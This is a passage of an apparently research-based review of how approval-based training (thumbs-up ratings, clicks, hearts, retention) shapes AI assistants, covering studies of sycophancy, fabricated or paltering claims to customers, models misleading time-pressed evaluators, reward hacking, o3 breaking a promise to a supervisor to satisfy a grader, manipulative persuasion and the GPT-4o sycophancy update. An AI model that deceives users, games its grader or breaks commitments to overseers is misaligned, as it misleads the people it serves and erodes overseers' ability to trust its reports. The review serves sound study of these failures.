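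The researchers focused on the cheapest of three products and created three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. In one version, the table showed that the product had the feature the customer wanted; in another, that it lacked the feature; and in the third, the entry was missing. A language model then read the assistant's reply and classified its claim about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain. The measure counts explicit positive claims that the table doesn't support.

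The researchers compared Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) with versions trained for immediate user satisfaction. For Llama 3, unsupported positive claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent when the table in the prompt had no entry for the feature, and from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when the table showed that the product lacked it. In the first case the model fabricated the claim, and in the second it contradicted its prompt. Correct positive claims also rose, from 87.5 to 97.8 percent.

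Training hurts the customer more than these figures suggest, because the assistant's "yes" becomes almost useless. Before training, the table supported about 73 percent of the assistant's positive claims. After training, it supported about 39 percent. The three versions were equally common in the test, so saying "yes" every time would have achieved 33 percent. Yet more than 80 percent of the trained model's replies earned the top satisfaction rating.

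Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had become confused about the facts. They put the same facts to it as multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, $p$. They then compared this with its claim to the customer, $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", using what they call the Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. The index is near 0 if the claims consistently match or consistently contradict the beliefs, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training, while the beliefs remained comparatively accurate. The model could therefore often answer a neutral question correctly but give a customer the wrong answer. The results for Wei and colleagues' courtroom models were less clear-cut, since later versions also became worse at recognising fabrications.

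The trained model also paltered more, which means it misled people with statements that are literally true, and a check for false statements alone would miss this. Paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points in the marketplace. With the other tactics controlled for, its association with worse purchases nearly doubled, from −0.49 to −0.89 on the study's measure of how well the choice served the buyer.

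The counts of paltering are less reliable than the counts of feature claims. The people Liang and colleagues asked to identify paltering and three other kinds of empty or misleading language barely agreed with one another. On a separate set of 2,400 scenarios outside the marketplace, with 100 kinds of assistant, these four kinds of language rose by only 8 to 10 points, much less than in the marketplace.

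### Human evaluators with little time

Both of these studies used language models for much of the judging. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training makes errors harder for people to catch. Using proximal policy optimization (PPO), they trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a coding model of the same size to solve programming problems.

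The question-answering experiments used two reward models. One was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. The other was specific to the task and trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

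Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how approval changed and how often they were wrong.

| Reward in training | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
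| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than if they had guessed randomly between the two possible answers to each question. They had the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, and most people would need far more than three minutes to read it.

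The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training it invented evidence that fitted its answer and argued for that answer more consistently. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

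### A replication that failed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. (Carroll also co-led the thumbs-up experiment.) The training program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer, and the reward models were never given the passages. In a rerun of the original training, the model learned to answer almost always "A" or almost always "B" and to focus on arguing for that answer.

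In the earlier equation $S = M + T$, merit could hardly vary, because the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Nearly all the variation in score had to come from tactics, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

The three researchers reran the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the original. This is the best evidence in these studies that training on an approval-based reward can make a model more accurate when the truth is available and the reward model can check it.

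In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but restored the cut passages. Accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so they concluded that the reward hacking had disappeared. This result doesn't rule out the main problem Wen and colleagues found, which was that people approved more wrong answers while accuracy stayed flat. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the errors that remained after their fixes had become more convincing.

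Wen and colleagues replied on the forum LessWrong, where a version of the critique was posted as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real evaluators don't have time to check long articles. The second point is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

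The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the problems, but the critics themselves would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the result depends on ten students, nine of whom made more errors after training (p = 0.049).

A more recent study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), suggests that the effect of preference training depends on which preferences it rewards. It reports 40 GRPO runs, half of which emphasised a particular value and half of which suppressed one. On a scale from 0 (strongly challenging the user) to 6 (explicitly validating them), 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a value ended above the neutral baseline of 2.61, and all 20 runs that suppressed one ended below it. However, most of the individual effects were small, and the uncertainty ranges of 38 runs overlapped the baseline's.

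### Learning to side with the grader

Besides strengthening particular habits, a reward might teach a model a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves the same as one that serves its users whenever the grader rewards what users want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models false beliefs to test whether they follow the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If each copy then does what it was taught the grader rewards, the model gives more weight to what the grader rewards than to what the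 leadership wants.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete its coding task only by using it. The early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

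The belief about completion did not make the late version dishonest, since that version had broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents. It became more honest because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which is a worrying reason for a model to be honest.

The pattern also appeared in purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. But on two of the four main tests, the increase was small and the evidence was mixed.

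This is one training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and its graders checked code instead of measuring user satisfaction. It doesn't show that thumbs-up training has the same effect. If thumbs-up training did, a model would look for whatever earns a good rating, even in situations unlike those it trained on. Removing the particular lies it told in training would then be a weak remedy, because it could find others.

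### What the experiments varied

The designs differ in ways that affect how much each result can support.

| Study | Source of the reward | Was the truth available to the model? | Could the source check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Yes, in the booking setting | No, the user couldn't see the error |
| Liang and colleagues | Immediate satisfaction | Yes, unless the entry was missing | No, the customer saw only prices |
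| Wen and colleagues, questions | Reward models of human judgments | Rarely, because of the cut passages | No, the reward model had no passage |
| Chandna and colleagues | General reward model | Yes | Yes, it had the passage |
| Højmark and colleagues | Automated graders in o3's training | Yes, in the promise test | Depends on the task |

False claims increased most clearly where the model had information that the source of the reward lacked. Accuracy rose substantially under an approval-based reward in only one case, where the model and the source of the reward both had the full passage. This fits the theory that dishonesty should occur mostly in claims the evaluator can't check, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. A direct test in the marketplace would be to train one assistant on customers who can see only the prices and another on customers who can also see the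 feature table.

The strength of the training is harder to compare. Williams and colleagues trained until the ratings levelled off, Wen and colleagues used PPO on a single task, and o3's training was a large commercial run. Only Højmark and colleagues tracked their effect over successive stages of a frontier lab's training, and it mostly grew. In the thumbs-up experiments, a few rounds were enough to cause serious harm, so a developer can't rely on stopping early. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and harm didn't increase much beyond what they had seen with one or two turns.

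## What human audiences reward

Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users liked, so their thumbs-up experiments don't show what real people reward. If people gave flattery low ratings and refused to deal with a model that pressured them, training on their responses would discourage both. There are hints that people don't respond this way. In El and Zou's small survey, people preferred the trained model's pitches, and in Wen and colleagues' study, hurried evaluators approved more wrong answers. But neither study isolated the effect of flattery or pressure.

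### Agreement in preference data

Developers often train reward models on comparisons in which people choose the better of two replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an influential early attempt to find out what those choices favour. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then predicted people's choices from these features:

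$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3 percent of new choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. People also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

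Six points may sound harmless, but training can magnify a small preference. Suppose people choose the more agreeable reply 56 percent of the time, other things being equal. In the standard model of such choices, its reward is then higher by $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or about 0.24. If training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by

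$$e^{0.24/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of agreement rise elevenfold, so a model that agreed with the user 10 percent of the time would end up agreeing 55 percent of the time. Training would magnify an equally strong preference for truth by the same factor, so the result depends on which preference is stronger when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether a reward model would score agreement with a mistaken user above a correction. To make the sycophantic reply as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 replies that agreed with the user for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest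 misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 percent of the time.

Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard. They didn't hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, so when they chose wrongly, it was probably because they couldn't tell which reply was right. A user who already believes the misconception might do worse.

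Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. One test asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat the mistake. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an older model, the mistake became less common. The same reward model can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the starting model and the method.

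A larger test from Meta suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker and more varied than the early result implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* covers HH-RLHF and two other datasets, and separates claims that deserve agreement from claims that don't. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred reply was the more validating one minus how often it was the less validating one.

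| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is therefore a preference for agreeing with people who are right. The worrying figure is the +23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge replies to their own messages, much like users who click a thumbs-up. When these visitors were wrong about a moral or personal matter, they clearly tended to choose the reply that took their side. However, the two replies usually come from different models, so the more validating one may also have been better in other ways.

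### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of personal question in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first asked 11 models for advice and measured how often each endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user 39 percent of the time, and the paper reports that the models did so 48 percent more often. That figure is in percentage points, since a chart caption in The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the models 38 to 55 points above people. The average model therefore endorsed the user about 87 percent of the time, more than twice as often as people did.

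These percentages include only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the user's action, which left 885 of the 3,027 questions for a typical model. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so the figures may not describe current models.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The human rate is zero only because of this selection, and the measure counts a model's simple misjudgments as sycophancy, but 51 percent is still a high rate of error in the poster's favor.

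They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

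| Participant's rating | Imagined conflict, varying the reply's style | Imagined conflict, varying its stated author | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply made them like it less but did not reduce its influence.

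A developer who trained on the quality ratings or intentions to return would therefore reward the sycophantic replies. Neither measure would capture the harm to the person waiting for an apology, because that person doesn't rate the chatbot.

The live study's comparison with a critical chatbot is weak. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told this chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had deliberately asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had probably behaved well and were right to rate the chatbot lower. The experiments with imagined conflicts are more convincing on this point because the criticism matched the community's verdict.

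None of the three experiments included a balanced adviser. Cheng and colleagues justify this by saying that people often read neutral replies as approval. That is reasonable, but it leaves open the most useful question, which is whether people prefer support to tactful disagreement. We know only that they prefer it to condemnation. In the live study, participants rated the quality of a chatbot that condemned them only about half a point lower, so tactful disagreement might lower ratings very little. Participants also only said they would come back, and nobody checked whether they did.

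### Users who notice the flattery

Many people complain about sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing business ideas they knew were bad or presenting their own writing as someone else's. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots, or noticed that it reversed its position when they rephrased the question. Many found the constant praise irritating and wrote instructions to stop it.

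Other users wanted the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. They estimate that about 9 percent of the discussion expressed serious concern. But they found the posts by searching an enthusiasts' forum for words related to sycophancy, so the figure is weak evidence of how many ordinary users object.

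People often resist manipulation when they recognise it. Most participants in Shi and colleagues' study rejected tactics they saw as deceptive, although a few found such tactics comforting, convenient or entertaining and preferred them. Participants often failed to notice flattery, however.

Recognising flattery may not cancel its effect. In 1997, Fogg and Nass had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them regardless of what they did. Those who knew the praise was meaningless still rated the computer, and their own performance, about as highly as those who believed it was sincere. The study is small and old, but it suggests that a user can know a compliment is meaningless and still give a better rating because of it.

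However, Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination fake. Cheng and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. In their first experiment, sycophancy raised participants' belief in the adviser's integrity when the reply sounded neutral, but the estimates imply that this gain nearly disappeared when the reply sounded warm and human.

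Complaints from users who dislike flattery would make a model less sycophantic on average. But Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to treat different users differently, so it could stop flattering the users who complain and keep flattering those who enjoy it. Complaints would then decrease without the users who enjoy flattery getting better advice.

### What made political arguments persuasive

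Persuading people is a different task from pleasing them, and the best evidence on persuasion comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with a control group's. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

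To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would shift. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This works like the best-of-sixteen example, with real people's opinions as the signal.

On average, the selection added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. It raised the effect of the smaller, eight-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

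The most persuasive conversations were full of checkable claims. The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, and telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the models were simply told to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion.

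Accuracy fell in several of the cases where persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. This version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower.

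Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent would be inaccurate. The average in their experiments was 5.6 claims, with 16.0 percent inaccurate. The number of accurate claims per conversation would therefore about triple, from 4.7 to 15.5, while the number of inaccurate ones would rise about sevenfold, from 0.9 to 6.6.

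### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that the false claims only came along with the larger number of claims and did not themselves change people's minds. When they told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it was, if anything, slightly less persuasive than when they told it to use facts (by 0.73 points, which could be chance). They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

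The fabrication test was weak, though, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. A change that small could hardly have had a visible effect on persuasion, even if lies persuaded people much better than facts. The second analysis is more informative, but it is a correlation, and the number of claims the models made varied between conversations for many reasons.

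The number of claims doesn't fully explain the reward model's success either. The reward model raised the Llama models' count by 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. It must also have selected for something else, such as better-chosen claims or a more agreeable tone.

Even if false claims persuade no better than true ones, rewarding persuasion can make a model less accurate. A model that gains from every additional claim will use the strong, true ones first and then add doubtful ones, which listeners rarely penalise. But if false claims have no persuasive advantage, developers could insist on accuracy without losing much persuasiveness, at least where there are enough true things to say. In the same experiments, training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 points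 without significantly changing how persuasive they were.

True information can be persuasive. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with 2,190 Americans who believed in them. The participants' belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

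In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was about as good at talking uncertain people into a conspiracy theory as out of one, and that people rated the version promoting the theory more highly. Restricting the model to accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The model was therefore better at debunking them than promoting them only under this restriction, which a reward for changing beliefs does not impose.

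### Whether pressure works

The largest test of manipulative tactics on people had mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and food supplements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade participants of an assigned view. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear, false urgency and turning people against a group, and gave another the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read arguments on cards.

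In the policy conversations, the researchers found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it didn't. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing participants' views on policy and getting them to sign a petition. The version told to manipulate did better at strengthening people's existing preferences about investments and at getting them to switch supplements. On most other measures the difference was not significant.

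Participants changed their views less often when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more often when it disparaged others or made participants doubt the information around them. We can't infer much about causes from this, because the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The eight tactics didn't include flattery or invented facts.

These results are only partly reassuring about training. Akbulut and colleagues instructed their model to use manipulative tactics, so it used them whether or not they worked. A model trained on people's responses would drop the tactics that put people off and keep the rest. It might stop using guilt and start disparaging others more.

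Simulated people seem to respond differently. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, in 1,000 scenarios. The more manipulative the advice, the less the user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. Emotional blackmail had the strongest association with low resistance, although guilt was associated with failure among Akbulut and colleagues' human participants. A version of GPT-4o also scored the conversations, and it may have been more likely to score the user as giving in when it recognised a reply as manipulative. Still, a developer who trained a model only on simulated users like these could end up with one that bullies customers and sells less.

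Pressure can also increase sales while angering customers. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz on manipulative web pages, in which subtle tactics more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service while aggressive ones caused a backlash. Despite the backlash, the aggressive tactics produced the most sign-ups. In the original 2021 paper, about 11 percent of people accepted a data-protection plan when the offer was plain, 26 percent when the page used mild tactics and 42 percent when it made refusing slow and tedious. A web page that obstructs people isn't the same as a chatbot that argues with them, but a system trained on sign-ups would have chosen the aggressive version.

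Friendliness may work better than pressure in negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 on an international contest in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm negotiators did better on all the main measures, including reaching deals, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. This is evidence that rewarding deals doesn't have to produce aggressive negotiators. But the negotiators were all language models, which warmth may sway more easily than it sways people, and a warm negotiator can still lie about the lowest price it would accept.

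### Patients and students

Hospitals and universities have collected ratings for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have compared those ratings with what happened to people later.

In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton and colleagues followed a national sample of American patients. The most satisfied quarter spent about 9 percent more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had a 26 percent higher risk of dying during the study, after adjustments for health and other differences. One interpretation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary drugs and tests. In a later study, some of the same researchers found that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who refused them a referral or a new medicine.

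Critics objected that very ill patients may get more attention from their doctors and appreciate it, which would link satisfaction with death even if the care was excellent. Fenton and colleagues could adjust only for the differences they measured. Most other research has found the opposite pattern. In 2013, Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies and found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. Ratings contain information about quality because patients can often tell whether a doctor listens and explains things, which is part of good medicine, but patients are less able to tell whether they needed an antibiotic.

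The evidence from teaching is stronger because it comes from random assignment. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam. Calculus professors who raised their students' marks in the introductory course tended to get better ratings, but their students did worse in later, more advanced courses. Both the ratings and the introductory exam, a fairly objective measure, therefore favoured professors who prepared students less well for later courses.

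Carrell and West suggest that these professors taught to the exam, while others taught a deeper understanding that helped students in later courses. In 2014, Braga and colleagues found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, where teachers whose students did better in later courses got worse ratings on average. Ratings reflected teachers' effectiveness more accurately in classes with more high-ability students, who may have been better able to judge during the course how much they were learning.

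## Products trained on clicks, reactions and retention

AI companies collect far more ratings than hospitals or universities do, and a few have published the results of training on them. Their tests involve thousands or millions of real users, which is a great advantage over testing with simulated customers. But the companies decide what to publish, and they mostly measure whether people clicked, approved or came back.

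### Longer conversations and return visits

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early attempt to make these chatbots more engaging. For each message, a six-billion-parameter model wrote four possible replies, and a small reward model picked the one to send. Chai only selected among replies and did not change the chatbot's parameters, so it used no reinforcement learning.

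The reward model learned from what users did after each reply. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing. In another, it counted as engaging unless the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply. A third version applied both tests. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

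The first version lengthened conversations by 23.6 percent and raised retention, the share of users still active on day 30, by 12.1 percent. The second lengthened conversations by 3.6 percent and raised retention by 24.7 percent. The combined version raised retention the most, by 30.3 percent. The reasons users keep talking evidently differ from the reasons they come back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the older chatbot Zo, found that users with the longest sessions tended to have fewer sessions.

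Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3 percent of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

Irvine and colleagues treat engagement as the goal for this kind of chatbot and report no measure of honesty or well-being. This is easier to defend when the chatbot plays a fictional pirate than when it plays a "mentor". The paper also looks like an unfinished draft, with "X%" in place of at least one result.

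### Ads that people click

Meta tested its ad-writing model much more rigorously. Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the model trained on clicks or one that had only learned to imitate example ads. Both suggested new versions of the advertiser's own text. Over ten weeks in early 2024, the click-trained model raised the click-through rate from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, a relative gain of 6.7 percent (p = 0.03).

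The reward model behind this gain was weak. Given a new pair of ads, it picked the one with more clicks about 57 percent of the time. A small advantage over chance is apparently enough to produce a gain when a model can learn from millions of examples.

But better wording may not explain the whole gain. Advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often. More versions to choose from could raise the click-through rate even if the average version were no better.

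Jiang and colleagues ran into over-optimisation. After a certain amount of training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. They used a second reward model and a small number of human judgments to choose a version from before this happened. These checks catch bad writing but can miss a false claim that is well written. They report no measure of whether the ads were accurate or whether people who clicked were glad they did.

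Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, which offers some protection. A shop owner who knows the headphones don't cancel noise can reject a suggestion describing them as noise-cancelling. But this doesn't help when the owner is happy to exaggerate.

### Hearts for a chatbot

Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts.

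In a randomised test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the lower weight and by 28 percent with the higher one, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain could be due to chance, because the significance test (p = 0.034) treats every prompt as independent even though one user may have written many of them.

The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The assistant also said goodbye more often. People often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent with the lower weight and 2.8 percent with the higher one. In one example, a user says hello and the assistant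 answers that it was nice chatting. With the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Chai and Meta both wanted to reward satisfaction, but Chai's first signal favoured replies that kept the conversation going, while Meta's favoured replies that ended it. A signal's side effects depend on when and why people give it, and developers may not notice them until they have trained on the signal.

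The heart model predicted the increase in hearts closely on average. Its mean score rose by about 18 and 33 percent for the two versions, both within the margin of error of the actual increases. We therefore can't blame the side effects mainly on poor prediction. The helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 with the lower weight and to 1.28 with the higher one. If the scores are on the usual scale for such reward models, the larger drop means that annotators would prefer the original assistant's reply about 56 percent of the time. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, violations rose from 11.4 percent to nearly 13 percent for both versions.

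Han and colleagues also noticed that the heart model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They don't report how accurate the trained assistants were. A reward that doesn't measure accuracy doesn't necessarily favour false answers, but this one was weighed against a helpfulness reward that presumably did favour correct ones, and helpfulness fell as the hearts were given more weight.

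### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-known failure with user feedback also involved a mixture of rewards. In April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

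OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally gave good results. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them. Some of the employees who try out each model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update.

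The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly repeated the signal OpenAI had just added to training. Such a test can reveal a prediction gap, since real users might not approve of the replies training had favoured, but it can't reveal a signal gap, because flattery that gets a thumbs-up in training also gets one in the test.

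The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What the thumbs ratings did

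OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May was more cautious, giving an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. They weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

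The thumbs ratings could plausibly have caused the problem. Meta's experiment shows that adding a reward for approval can weaken the effect of other rewards, and the simulations by Williams and colleagues show that approval ratings alone can produce serious sycophancy. But OpenAI has not demonstrated that the ratings were the cause here. In its two statements, it doesn't compare the update with an otherwise identical model trained without them, or say how much weight they had in the reward. The rollback undid all the changes at once, so it doesn't show whether the ratings were responsible.

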